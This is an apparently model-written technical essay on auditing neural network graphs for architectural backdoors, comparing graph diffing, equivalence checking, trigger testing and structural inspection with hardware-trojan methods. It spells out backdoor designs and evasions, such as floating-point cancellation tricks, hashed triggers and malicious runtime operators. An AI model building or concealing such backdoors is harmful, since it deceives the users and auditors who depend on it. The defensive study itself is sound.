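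The program pairs nodes with equal fingerprints. A change near the input alters every fingerprint after it, so the program also works backwards from the outputs, pairing nodes that have the same operator and send their outputs to the same places. Any unpaired node was either added or removed.

Every node of f has a match in g, because the attacker did not change f's computation, but about ten nodes of g have no match in f. Three new edges run from the input to the nodes that select tokens. An added node, which sums f's scores and c·d(x), replaces f's last node as the source of the final scores. The auditor therefore sees a path from the input to the scores that bypasses the whole classifier. The constants on that path reveal the three positions, the three tokens and the answer that c favours.

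The comparison reveals added nodes just as easily whether the trigger is common or rare, and whichever operators the nodes use, so it would also reveal Briglia and colleagues' smooth detector.

Childress and colleagues are more pessimistic about graph comparison. They write that it frequently fails when an attacker splits the logic into fragments across many layers, because each fragment relies on the network's normal activity. A comparison of operators would miss one of their examples, TrojanNet, which hides a second model by rearranging weights. If the fragments are operators, however, a comparison with the exact original still lists each of them. It is harder to recognise that several small, scattered changes belong together, especially when the list also contains many harmless ones.

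### Harmless differences

Exporters and optimisers rewrite graphs to make them faster. Suppose one node computes 3x, and the next subtracts 1 and doubles the result. Since 2(3x − 1) = 6x − 2, an exporter can replace the two nodes with one that multiplies by 6 and subtracts 2. Exporters often do this when a normalisation step follows a convolution. A simple comparison of the two graphs would show a missing node and changed constants, although both graphs compute the same function.

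A large model may have hundreds of such differences. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *(A)iSpy* that the optimised graph depends on the source graph, software versions, optimisation level and hardware. They add that optimised graphs have no canonical form and no public registry.

The auditor can remove many harmless differences by bringing both graphs to a standard form. This means applying the same rules to each graph, for example:

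- Calculate in advance anything that depends only on constants.
- Delete nodes that do nothing or whose results no other node uses.
- Split merged operators into elementary ones.
- Put the inputs of every addition in a fixed order.

These rules should never hide a working backdoor. If g differs from f on even one input, rules that preserve each graph's function cannot turn both into the same graph with the same constants. However, two graphs that compute the same function can still differ after every rule has been applied. Settling those cases requires a proof that the graphs agree on all inputs.

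The argument assumes that the rules are correct, but existing tools are not always reliable. Schulz and colleagues cite Louloudakis and Rajan, who tested the ONNX Optimizer on more than 500 models. About 9% of the optimisations crashed or produced invalid models, and optimisation changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the image classifiers. An auditor would do better with a small set of simple rules than with a general-purpose optimiser.

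Rounding is also a problem because it can make 2(3x − 1) and 6x − 2 differ in the last digit. If the auditor ignores small differences between constants, an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai measured this for quantised weights. With enough tolerance for ordinary variation between computers, their statistics failed to detect random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, and also failed to detect a targeted edit.

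Making the conversion repeatable is safer, because an honest copy then matches exactly. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting gave identical files on all the machines they tested. The setting stops the compiler from merging a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. A developer who similarly fixes the exporter's version and settings could let others check an exported graph with a hash alone.

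### When the graphs match but the models differ

Two models with identical graphs can have different weights. Rahaman and colleagues showed this with a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models. The add-on changed the labels of one chosen group of images while a ResNet-18 image classifier trained. The attack succeeded on 69.35% of its targets and reduced overall accuracy by only 1.68 percentage points. The exported model differed from a clean one only in the values of its weights. Both had the same 49 nodes in the same order, the same tensor shapes, the same 42 stored arrays and the same file size, 42.65 MB.

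A graph comparison correctly finds nothing here because the attack adds no logic. Hashes wouldn't help either, because the victim trained the model with compromised software and never had a clean version to hash. In another test, Rahaman and colleagues edited the weights of a finished model, with 38.19% success. A hash of the original file would expose that change.

They also built an attack that comes closer to added logic. An ONNX file gives only the name of each operator, and the runtime supplies the code that runs it. In a block of a language model, they used a node with the name, settings and tensor shapes of a common normalisation operator. Their code for the node computed the correct result but also copied the hidden state to memory where an attacker could collect it. The node looked legitimate in a standard graph viewer, much as an XNOR cell can look like an XOR cell under a microscope.

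Unlike the chip inspector, the auditor can check the code that the name refers to. Comparing hashes of the runtime and any add-on libraries with those of trusted copies would reveal the substituted code, and running the model on a clean installation would keep that code from executing.

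## The case for proving that two graphs compute the same function

Two graphs that compute the same function can still look different after a comparison program converts both to a standard form. The remaining differences might come from an exporter that merged three operations into one, or from an attacker who made a branch look like such a merger. Chip designers have the same problem whenever software rewrites a circuit to make it smaller or faster. They use equivalence checking, which tries to prove that two designs give the same output on every input or find an input on which they differ.

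Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, list equivalence checking among the countermeasures to hardware trojans. They explain that a proof covers every input, not just those tested, so an attacker cannot evade it by making the trigger rare.

### How chip designers do it

The checker joins the two circuits into one, called a miter. It feeds both circuits the same inputs and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to a gate that outputs 1 if they differ. A final gate outputs 1 if any of those gates does. The checker then passes the miter to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for an input that makes the final gate output 1. If the solver finds one, the circuits differ. If it proves that none exists, they are equivalent. The solver may also run out of time or memory and give no answer.

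A circuit with 200 input wires has about 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. Solvers can rule out large groups of inputs at once, but a big circuit can still be too hard for them if they compare only the final outputs. Checkers therefore look for matched internal points, which are wires in the two designs that always carry the same value. Suppose both designs contain the same multiplier, and the checker has already proved that the two copies receive equal inputs. Their outputs must then be equal, so the checker can replace both multipliers with a single unknown value and ignore how a multiplier works. Working from the inputs to the outputs, it removes the shared parts this way, and the solver has to analyze only the places where the designs differ. The method scales to large circuits because two versions of a chip usually have most of their structure in common.

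Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, use a miter to look for trojans in circuits that do one job, such as encryption. They prove that the signals the inputs can reach within one clock cycle agree, then rely on that agreement when proving the next cycle. They also let the solver start the circuit in any internal state, so a proof about a few clock cycles covers every possible history of earlier inputs. (Their miter contains two copies of the suspect design, so they need no golden reference.)

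### Checking the running example

The following calculation is an original derivation, not a published result. The auditor has the honest classifier f and wants to know whether g(x) = f(x) + c·d(x) computes the same function. If the checker looked only at the outputs, it would have to reason about every layer of the classifier. But all of f's nodes also appear in g, with the same weights and the same input, so the checker can match them one by one. By the time it reaches the scores, it has proved that both copies of f produce the same list of numbers, which it can call y. The question is then whether any x satisfies

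y ≠ y + c·d(x)

Subtracting y from both sides leaves c·d(x) ≠ 0. The auditor can see in the file that c is not zero, so they only need to determine whether d(x) can ever be non-zero.

The solver can find an input that makes d(x) equal 1 using only the few nodes that compute d(x). The detector outputs 1 when three tokens equal three stored numbers, so the solver returns an input with those numbers in the three positions. That input contains the trigger, and running g on it reveals the payload. Random testing would almost certainly never find such an input. Matching time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the solver's work is the same whether f has a million weights or a trillion.

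The same reduction works for other payloads. If the attacker multiplies the scores by 1 − d\*(x), the graphs differ only where y·d\*(x) is non-zero. If the attacker adds a steering vector s·T(x) to a hidden state, the checker matches everything before that point and tests whether s·T(x) can be non-zero. If the backdoor keeps a marker in a language model's cache, the checker can treat the cache as an input with arbitrary contents, just as Duque Antón and colleagues allow any starting state. If both graphs always produce the same scores and updated cache after one run, they agree throughout a conversation.

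The reduction helps less if the detector reads the model's own predictions, as in HiddenLayer's backdoor for German shepherds. The solver can easily find scores that activate the detector, but finding a photograph that produces those scores requires reasoning about the whole network. An attacker can also make the detector hard to solve. Because Langford and colleagues' gates can form any logic circuit, deciding whether d(x) can equal 1 is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. In both situations the proof of equivalence fails, so an auditor with a trusted original can reject the release without seeing the trigger.

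### Rounding

Exact equality is too strict a test for most converted models because of floating-point rounding. One solution is to analyze the graphs as if they computed with exact real numbers. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this to check plans for training a language model on many processors. Rounding never causes a false alarm in this tool, but the tool does not check for errors caused by rounding.

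An attacker could exploit that gap. The construction below is another original derivation. Let d(x) be the usual detector, and define

p(x) = (d(x) + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − d(x)

For real numbers, p(x) is always zero, so a checker that uses real arithmetic would cancel it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000, so p(x) is −1 when d(x) is 1, if the computer performs the operations in the order written. The graph f(x) − c·p(x) then contains the same backdoor as g but still passes the check. The auditor can prevent this by using a solver that models floating-point arithmetic exactly. Such solvers are slow, but they would only have to handle the nodes that the checker could not match.

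The other solution is to allow small differences. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that treats two intermediate values as a possible match if they agree to within 10⁻², in absolute or relative terms. In the running example, a payload of 50 is far outside that tolerance when the trigger is present. A steering payload could be harder to detect if the attacker split it into small changes across many layers.

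A tolerance can also make a counterexample more useful. Briglia and colleagues' smooth detector never outputs exactly zero, so over the real numbers the modified graph differs slightly from the original on every prompt. A solver that searches for any difference might return a prompt without the trigger token, but if it searches for a difference above 0.01, it has to return one that contains the token.

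### Rewrites and new weights

Many legitimate changes replace one group of operators with another. A checker can handle them with rewrite rules, each stating that two small patterns compute the same thing. For example, taking elements 10 to 50 of a list and then elements 5 to 20 of the result is the same as taking elements 15 to 30 of the original list, counting from zero and leaving out the last position each time. XLA, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models, has more than 175 such rules. Researchers have verified 115 of them in full generality, according to *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025).

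Several recent checkers apply rewrite rules inside an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. When a rule applies, the checker adds the new form to the group and keeps the old one, so it doesn't have to guess the right order of rewrites. If two nodes use the same operator and their inputs belong to the same groups, the checker merges them. It has proved the graphs equivalent once their outputs are in the same group.

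Operator fusion is harder to check because a solver may have no formula for what the fused code does. Engineers often save time by replacing several operators with one piece of code written for a particular processor. Zhan and colleagues compared models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the same models in vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Transformers computes part of the attention mechanism with separate operators, while vLLM uses a single fused one. Emerge runs both versions, notes which intermediate values agree and constructs a rule that would explain the agreement. It then tries to prove the rule with a solver and, if that fails, tests it on random inputs.

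The solver proved 64 of the 86 rules that Emerge used across five pairs of models, and the other 22 only passed random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule cause a wrong result, but they were looking for accidental bugs. A backdoored g gives the same scores as f on almost every input, so a rule equating the two would pass random tests. If the solver could not model the operators involved, Emerge might accept the backdoor as a harmless rewrite. An auditor should therefore rely only on proved rules, or read the tested ones by hand. Emerge also has no information about branches that its chosen inputs never activate, such as a dormant trojan. It missed three of the 13 known bugs in its evaluation, two of them because the inputs did not activate the relevant branch.

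Quantisation changes the function a model computes. If a converter stores a weight of 0.30 as 0.25, the quantised model gives slightly different scores on almost every input, and a solver would correctly report a difference even if the model had no backdoor. The shared layers also no longer cancel, because their weights differ. An auditor who can repeat the quantisation on the trusted original can use the result as the reference.

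To check for architectural backdoors, the checker can instead treat the weights as unknown inputs that both graphs share, and prove that the graphs agree whatever values the weights take. This also works for fine-tuned models. Lu and colleagues' tool already replaces its tensors with symbols in this way. The auditor then needs a trusted architecture, including any quantisation steps, but not trusted weights. The proof would show that the release contains no logic beyond that architecture, but it would not exclude a backdoor in the weights.

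### When the graphs do not line up

If the checker finds few matched points, the solver has to analyze the networks themselves. A ReLU either passes a number through or replaces it with zero, so each one doubles the number of cases. A network with only 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but not reliably enough for networks with millions of ReLUs. Shafique and colleagues note that this complexity usually limits neural network verification to bounded regions of the input, whereas a trigger can be anywhere.

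Lu and colleagues call the general problem of proving two models equivalent "theoretically broad and intractable". They make it manageable by considering only ordinary neural networks and standard ways of dividing the work between processors. An auditor probably couldn't prove equivalence if somebody had redesigned the architecture or trained a smaller model to imitate the original, because the two models' internal values would no longer correspond.

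### Tools for large models

When the graphs correspond, recent tools can check very large models. Their developers wanted to find accidental errors in distributed models, which run on many processors because they are too large for one. A programmer might forget to add up partial results from different processors, and the model would give worse answers without crashing. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a tool that compares the graph for a single device with the distributed version.

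| Tool | Graphs compared | Largest model and time | Known bugs found | New problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify (Lu and colleagues) | Single-device and distributed training | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters: 9.0 hours | 14 of 14 | Three kinds of faulty plan |
| Scalify (Zulkifli and colleagues) | Single-device and distributed inference (running a trained model) | Llama-3.1, 405 billion parameters: 2 min 37 s | 17 of 19 | 5 |
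| Emerge (Zhan and colleagues) | Transformers and vLLM | Mistral, 12 billion parameters: 350 s | 10 of 13 | 8 |

The times are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues checked a complete training step, with plans for up to 8,192 processors, on a machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues checked only inference on 32 processor cores, and ran their tool on an ordinary six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but Lu and colleagues report 8.0 hours.

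Both tools rely on matching points inside the two graphs. TrainVerify cuts the graphs into corresponding stages and proves each pair of stages equal, which implies that the whole models are equal. Scalify cuts the graphs at layer boundaries and reuses its results for layers with identical structure. Without these cuts, it ran out of resources on a model with only 8 billion parameters. If an attacker changed one layer of a 126-layer model, Scalify would have to check that layer separately but could still reuse its results for the others, so the change would add little work.

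TrainVerify also reduces the size of the tensors. Every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers, so the tool can check a small version of the matrices. Lu and colleagues prove that the result extends to the full size for operators that apply one formula at every position, or that combine all elements in a uniform way, such as a sum. The theorem doesn't cover the detector in the running example, because the detector singles out three positions. If the tool shortened the input to two tokens, at least one of those positions would disappear. An auditing version would have to keep any dimension with singled-out positions at full size.

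Some tools can fail to prove that two equivalent graphs are equivalent. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) accept this in return for speed in *It Takes Two to Entangle*. Their tool, Entangle, checks distributed versions of GPT, Qwen2 and Llama-3 in 10 to 245 seconds, but it assumes that both graphs use the same fused operators and perform their operations in the same order. If a correct model breaks that assumption, Entangle may report a bug that doesn't exist, although Wang and colleagues encountered no false alarms in their evaluation. False alarms are the better kind of error for an audit, since they take up the auditor's time but don't let a backdoor through.

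### Checking a conversion

Equivalence checking works best when someone converts or compiles a model and still has a trusted copy of the original, such as a developer who exports a PyTorch model to ONNX. The two graphs usually share most of their structure, and the developer can give the checker rules for the rewrites the exporter is allowed to make. Compiler researchers call this approach translation validation. It requires a proof only that one particular output matches its input, not that the converter is correct in general. Childress and colleagues note that developers rarely re-check an exported model against the version they validated, so even an occasional check would be an improvement.

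The developer should match the inputs and outputs of the two graphs independently of the converter, because this matching determines what the proof establishes. TrainVerify gets its record of which tensors correspond between the graphs from the software that produced the distributed plan, which is reasonable for finding accidental errors. A malicious converter, however, could leave a correct but unused copy of the scores in the graph and label it as the output to compare.

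The auditor also has to know that the checker received the complete graph. An ONNX file contains the complete graph, but if a release defines its operations in Python, tools such as Emerge have to capture the graph from the code. Zhan and colleagues warn that omissions during capture can hide behaviour. A graph-level proof also does not cover the code that later executes each operator, so it cannot rule out an attack like ImpNet if the compiler inserts the backdoor after the last graph that the auditor checks.

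Finally, if the original graph has a backdoor, any graph proven equivalent to it has the same backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu's backdoor survived faithful conversions, which an equivalence checker would correctly pass. Someone who downloads only the converted file would need to obtain the source model and have some other reason to trust it before using the method.

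## The case for searching for the trigger by testing

An equivalence proof needs a second graph for comparison, and most people who download a model have only one. Testing seems to avoid this problem. A backdoor has to change the model's behavior when the trigger is present, so an auditor who feeds in the right input will see the change and can show it to anyone who doubts it. The hard part is finding that input. Chip engineers call this search "logic testing", and their methods are now somewhat more systematic than guessing.

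### Driving rare signals in a chip

Attackers often build a hardware trigger out of signals already in the circuit. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra (2023) define a signal's rareness as the probability of its less likely value, 0 or 1. If each input of an AND gate is independently 1 half the time, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its rareness is 0.25. A second AND gate that takes this output and another such input outputs 1 only an eighth of the time, and the final output of a long chain of these gates hardly ever changes. A trojan that fires only when four such rarely changing signals all take their rare values at once will seldom fire in an ordinary test.

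A tester can't try every combination. One small benchmark circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009), in *MERO*, therefore aimed at the signals one by one:

1. Simulate the clean circuit on 100,000 random inputs and list the signals that take one of their values at most 20% of the time.
2. Sort the random inputs by how many of these signals they drive to the rare value.
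3. Go through the sorted inputs, flip one bit at a time, and keep each flip that produces more rare values.
4. Save the altered input as a test if it helps a signal that still needs more activations. Stop when every listed signal has taken its rare value N times.

The repetition makes it more likely that several rare values will occur together. Suppose a trigger needs q independent signals, each of which takes its rare value with probability p. Tests that give one signal its rare value N times should activate the whole trigger about N·p^(q−1) times. The method therefore weakens quickly as triggers get longer. With p = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the value Chakraborty and colleagues used, the expected number of activations is 200 for two signals, 8 for four and 0.3 for six.

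On average over eight benchmark circuits, MERO's tests activated 93.5% of four-signal triggers and produced a visible error for 82.8%. The 100,000 random inputs activated 88.7% and exposed 72.3%, while standard tests for manufacturing defects exposed only 13.4%. MERO's main advantage over random testing was that it needed about 85% fewer tests. On two of the circuits, random inputs activated more triggers than MERO did. Detection rates were lower than activation rates because a trojan can activate without its error reaching an output.

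### Activating compatible signals together

MERO does badly on larger designs. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) reports that MERO activated only 0.2% of triggers on a small processor with 23,511 gates. Later methods look for compatible signals, which a single input can drive to their rare values at the same time. TARMAC, for example, uses a solver to check every pair of rare signals and then samples groups in which all the pairs are compatible. The solver then looks for an input that activates the whole group. This is efficient because one input covers every trigger an attacker could make from the group. A group of 50 signals contains 230,300 possible four-signal triggers.

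Gohil and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to find large groups of compatible signals. The program adds one signal at a time. Its reward is the square of the group's new size if the signal is compatible with the rest, and zero otherwise. A solver then turns the largest groups into tests. On four benchmark circuits, these tests activated 95.75% of triggers on average, compared with 83.5% for TARMAC and 27.75% for random inputs. On the processor, 1,304 tests generated this way activated 97% of triggers, while 25,000 random tests activated none.

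The paper's headline figure is a 169-fold reduction in the number of tests, but nearly all of it comes from two of the seven circuits, where the reduction was more than 500-fold. On the other five, it was between 1.01-fold and 5-fold.

Both methods start from a golden netlist, the clean version of the design, which the tester simulates to learn which signals are rare. The tester also needs the clean design, or some equivalent, to know the correct output for each test. *AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the defender knows the circuit's correct response to any test input.

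### Triggers that avoid rare signals

Attackers can also use published research on these tests to design trojans that evade them. *TroLL* (Liu, Jayasena and colleagues, 2023) describes a trojan that rare-signal tests tend to miss. The design is based on logic locking, a defence against piracy that makes a chip work correctly only with a secret key. Some locking schemes contain one block that corrupts the output for very few input patterns and another that undoes the corruption when the key is right. Keeping the first block and removing the second leaves a trojan whose trigger the attacker can choose.

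The trigger was chosen by simulating many random inputs and picking one that drives no signal in the original circuit to a very rare value. Tests designed to produce rare values therefore lead away from the trigger. The adapted tests add inputs designed to produce common values. The table gives the share of trojans found, as a range over three circuits with 100 trojans of each kind.

| Tests | Rare-signal trojans | TroLL, 12-bit trigger | 16-bit | 20-bit | 24-bit |
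|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERO | 83–100% | 5–62% | 0–8% | 0–1% | 0% |
| TARMAC | 100% | 0–15% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted MERO | 99–100% | 100% | 59–85% | 8–11% | 0–1% |
| Adapted TARMAC | 100% | 99–100% | 34–45% | 4–6% | 0% |
| Random inputs | 96–100% | 86–99% | 10–33% | 1–5% | 0% |

The original methods made a wrong assumption about TroLL's trigger and did worse than random inputs. The right assumption helped only for triggers a few bits longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods based purely on testing are unlikely to keep working as triggers get longer, because each extra bit halves the share of inputs that a fixed number of tests can cover.

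Liu and colleagues' argument assumes that a dishonest factory inserted the trojan and that the defender has only the original netlist. A defender with the altered netlist could directly target the extremely rare signal that the trojan's trigger detector adds to the circuit. The auditor of a released model, by contrast, has the altered graph but not the original.

### Testing a released model

If the running example, g(x) = f(x) + c·d(x), now has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random input contains the three-token trigger with probability 1/32,000³, or about 3 in 10¹⁴. A million random tests find it with probability about 3 in 10⁸. At a million tests a second, far faster than any large model runs, the auditor would need almost nine months for an even chance of finding it.

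Testing with ordinary text is no better if the trigger is unusual. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) measures triggers by entropy, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one if the defender already knows its type. The trigger in the running example has about 45 bits of entropy. The text trigger in *ImpNet*, a pattern of gaps between seven uses of the word "and", has only 22 bits, yet it never occurs in Wikipedia. A tester who knew the scheme could try all of the roughly 4.8 million possibilities on a small model. The paper's image trigger has 300 bits, too many for such a search.

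Short or loosely defined triggers are much easier to find. The detector that Briglia and colleagues built fires if a particular token appears anywhere in the prompt. A tester could put 1,000 different tokens in each prompt and cover the vocabulary in 32 runs, just as one DETERRENT test covers many triggers. HiddenLayer's Phi-3 backdoor activates when the words of its trigger phrase appear in any order, so a prompt listing the whole vocabulary would activate it, if the model could take a prompt that long.

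The auditor can also watch the intermediate values, which makes even the three-token trigger easy to find. Suppose each test puts the same token at all three positions that the detector reads. After 32,000 tests, one for each token in the vocabulary, each of the three comparisons has output 1 exactly once, and the auditor knows all three tokens. If the auditor saw only the final scores, these tests would reveal nothing unless the three tokens were identical.

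An attacker can remove these partial matches by having the graph combine the tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃ into one number, 32,000²·t₁ + 32,000·t₂ + t₃, and compare it with a single stored constant. The comparison would then stay at 0 until all three tokens were right. Testing would again be hopeless, but the auditor could recover the trigger from the constant with two divisions.

### Working backwards from a comparison

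A solver can do this kind of arithmetic automatically. The procedure below is an original sketch, not a published method:

1. Run the model on several thousand ordinary inputs, record the intermediate values, and list those that never change.
2. For each of them, ask a solver for an input that would change it.
3. Run the model on that input and look at the output.

In the running example, c·d(x) is zero on every ordinary input, so it goes on the list of unchanging values. The solver then works backwards from the three comparisons to their stored constants and recovers the trigger, as it does at the end of an equivalence check. The auditor doesn't need a second graph this time, because the list identifies where the solver should search.

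The same approach works for the NAND gates of Langford and colleagues because solvers can usually handle small logic circuits easily. ImpNet's conditional logic converts a true-or-false result to a number and multiplies by it. The approach should work there too if the auditor can get the graph from inside the compiler or reconstruct it from machine code.

Some values in a model without a backdoor also never change in ordinary use. For example, a model may check for an empty input or limit numbers that grow too large. The solver will also find inputs that change these values, so the auditor can't treat every input it returns as a trigger.

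### Where working backwards fails

The solver fails if the detector uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but nobody knows how to reverse. A cryptographic hash of the tokens is the obvious choice. The attacker still needs a long trigger, because the auditor can cut the detector out of the graph and run it alone. At a billion inputs a second, the auditor could try all 33 trillion combinations of three tokens in about nine hours.

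As in equivalence checking, the solver may also fail if the detector reads learned features or class scores, because it must then reason about the layers that produce them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows how hard such problems can be in theory. It proves that, for a ReLU network, it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether some patch, placed over a fixed region of the image, sends every image to a chosen class. Even checking a proposed patch means proving that it works on every possible image, whereas a computer can quickly check a proposed answer to a problem such as satisfiability.

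This result concerns the worst case, but an auditor can pose an easier question. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) checks only whether a trigger of limited size exists that works at a given success rate. The method combines a sample of images with abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If it can't prove that no such trigger exists, it uses an optimiser to search for one. However, an architectural backdoor's trigger can exceed the size limit because it can be spread over the whole input.

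Triggers that build up over several generation steps are a third difficulty. A language model could store one part of the trigger in its cache and change its reply only after a second part arrives in a later message. To find the whole sequence, the solver must analyze one copy of the graph for each step. The text the model generates between the two parts also depends on its learned weights.

Chip testers avoid much of this problem with scan chains, which let them load values directly into a chip's memory cells and so test each step of a trigger separately. The auditor can do the same by letting the solver choose the cache's contents, as in an equivalence check. But the solver may return a cache that no real conversation could produce, so the auditor still has to check whether one could.

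### Trigger inversion with gradients

Many searches for backdoors in neural networks use trigger inversion. The tester starts with a candidate trigger and improves it using gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input value changed slightly. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that makes the model assign images to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

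Gradients are little help against an exact trigger detector. A comparison outputs 0 until its input matches the stored value, so a slight change in the input normally has no effect and the gradient is zero. At the point where the output jumps to 1, the gradient doesn't exist. The sign function in Langford and colleagues' gates has the same flat shape. A gradient-based search therefore can't distinguish a candidate with two of the three tokens right from one with none right.

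Text adds another obstacle. Tokens are whole numbers and can't change slightly, so gradient methods usually adjust the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's first layer produces from the tokens. The detector in the running example takes the tokens themselves as input, so changing the embeddings doesn't change d(x), and the search could not activate the backdoor even with a perfect gradient.

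A gradient search may fail even when the trigger detector is a smooth formula. In Briglia and colleagues' detector, the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ when the token's number is off by one, and rounds to zero when it is off by ten. A gradient search would probably find the checkerboard trigger of Bober-Irizar and colleagues, because their formula's output grows steadily as the contrast in a block increases. They pointed out, though, that an attacker could build logic gates instead.

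An auditor could restore the gradient by replacing each comparison in a copy of the graph with a gentle slope around its stored constant. This is pointless for a simple detector, because the constant already reveals the trigger. It might help when the detector takes learned features as input, because the gradient could guide the search through the layers that the solver cannot handle.

Inversion usually assumes a universal trigger, one pattern that works on every input. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) describes an attack that generates a different trigger for each input, partly because current defences find universal triggers easily.

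### Searching without gradients

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers by running the model, without access to its gradients or internals. The tester first chooses a template, such as a patch of unknown size, position and pattern. The program then uses a technique called simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger of that type, makes a small random change and measures whether the trigger works better. It keeps improvements and, early in the search, often accepts changes that make the trigger worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one.

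The attack success rate is a poor guide for the search, because a slightly better trigger may not change the label of any image. Popovic and colleagues replaced it with a smoother score, the average over a few clean images of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability that the model gives the target class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, and λ sets how sharply the score rises. A trigger that brings an image closer to the target class now improves the score even if the label stays the same.

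In tests on 2,000 models from a public competition, the method outperformed all 39 entries. It separated backdoored from clean models perfectly, except when the trigger was a patch on small images of handwritten digits. In that case, a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one about 90% of the time. Each search took about a minute or less per class on one graphics processor.

Childress and colleagues see DeBackdoor as a viable way to uncover architectural backdoors. Popovic and colleagues' threat model allows the attacker to change the architecture, but all eight attacks they tested put the backdoor in the weights of an image classifier. The difference matters because a trained network usually responds a little to something that resembles the trigger, so the search can follow small changes in the score towards the trigger. An exact detector responds only to the trigger itself. In the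 running example, the score would change only because the rest of the model reacts to the new words, so the search would drift towards words that the classifier associates with the target answer. Even if the search were given the three positions, it would have about a 3 in 10¹⁰ chance of finding the trigger in 10,000 steps, the usual number in the experiments.

DeBackdoor should do better when the backdoor's trigger detector accepts many different inputs. A pure red pixel anywhere in the image triggers HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor, for example, so a search over coloured patches would probably find a trigger.

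Popovic and colleagues compare their tool to antivirus software, because it can miss an attack that fits none of its templates. The tool did detect some attacks that use a different trigger for each image, because training had also taught those models to respond to a universal trigger. A backdoor built from exact architectural logic isn't learned through training, so it would not create a universal trigger as a by-product.

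### Recognising a wrong output

A test is useful only if the tester can tell that the output is wrong. An auditor without a golden design can use labelled examples, but a single misclassification is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Popovic and colleagues call a model backdoored if one trigger sends more than 95% of a set of varied images to the same class, whether or not anyone planted the backdoor deliberately. This test needs no reference model, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. For one type of attack, backdoored models averaged as low as 59% on this measure, while clean models averaged 10% to 16%. An auditor with a collection of clean models could lower the threshold accordingly, but one who has only a single downloaded model can't.

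Clean models can also have triggers. In the digit experiments, a large enough patch could turn almost any digit into an 8, so the search found a "natural" backdoor in models nobody had attacked. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* reports working triggers in some supposedly benign networks. Such a trigger is a weakness, but it isn't evidence that someone added logic to the network.

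Another option, suggested by Clifford and colleagues, is to run each input twice, once with a little random noise that would destroy a delicate trigger, and look for a complete change in the output. This doubles the computation, and they expect that an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. It also works only on inputs that already contain the trigger, so it suits a model in use better than an audit. They say that metamorphic testing, which rewrites a program without changing its meaning and checks that the results stay the same, would not reveal their backdoor.

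Text output is harder to judge than labels, because a prompt has many acceptable replies and a steering payload doesn't always succeed. Childress and colleagues also warn that tests for sudden shifts in the model's confidence may miss a trigger that barely changes the output.

An auditor who has found an input that activates a suspicious node can avoid much of this by editing the graph. They run the model on that input twice, once as released and once with the node fixed at its usual value. Any difference between the two outputs comes from the node. In the running example, fixing d(x) at 0 turns g back into f, bit for bit, which gives the auditor the missing reference for that input. But fixing a node in a legitimate routing layer would also change the output, so the auditor still has to judge whether a designer could have wanted the difference.

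## The case for reading the graph for suspicious structure

An auditor who cannot find the trigger may still be able to recognise the logic that detects it. That logic has to pick out one rare pattern among a vast number of possible inputs, so its output depends on many inputs but hardly ever changes. Little legitimate logic has this property, and chip engineers have based several methods on it for checking purchased design blocks, where the buyer has the complete netlist but no golden reference to compare it with.

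### Idle logic in a netlist

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced unused circuit identification (UCI), a tool that runs the design's ordinary tests and records the value on every wire. If one wire feeds into another and the two carry the same value in every test, the circuitry between them has had no effect, and the tool flags it. Hicks and colleagues combined UCI with BlueChip, a system that disables the flagged circuits in hardware and uses software in their place while the chip runs. A false alarm should therefore slow the chip somewhat but not break it.

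Two more methods, VeriTrust and FANCI, appeared in 2013. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) compares them with UCI on a small circuit. The circuit's output is normally 1 only if two data inputs, d₁ and d₂, are both 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂, and when both are 1, the output equals d₂ regardless of d₁. UCI flags the trojan because one internal wire always equals the output when the trigger is absent.

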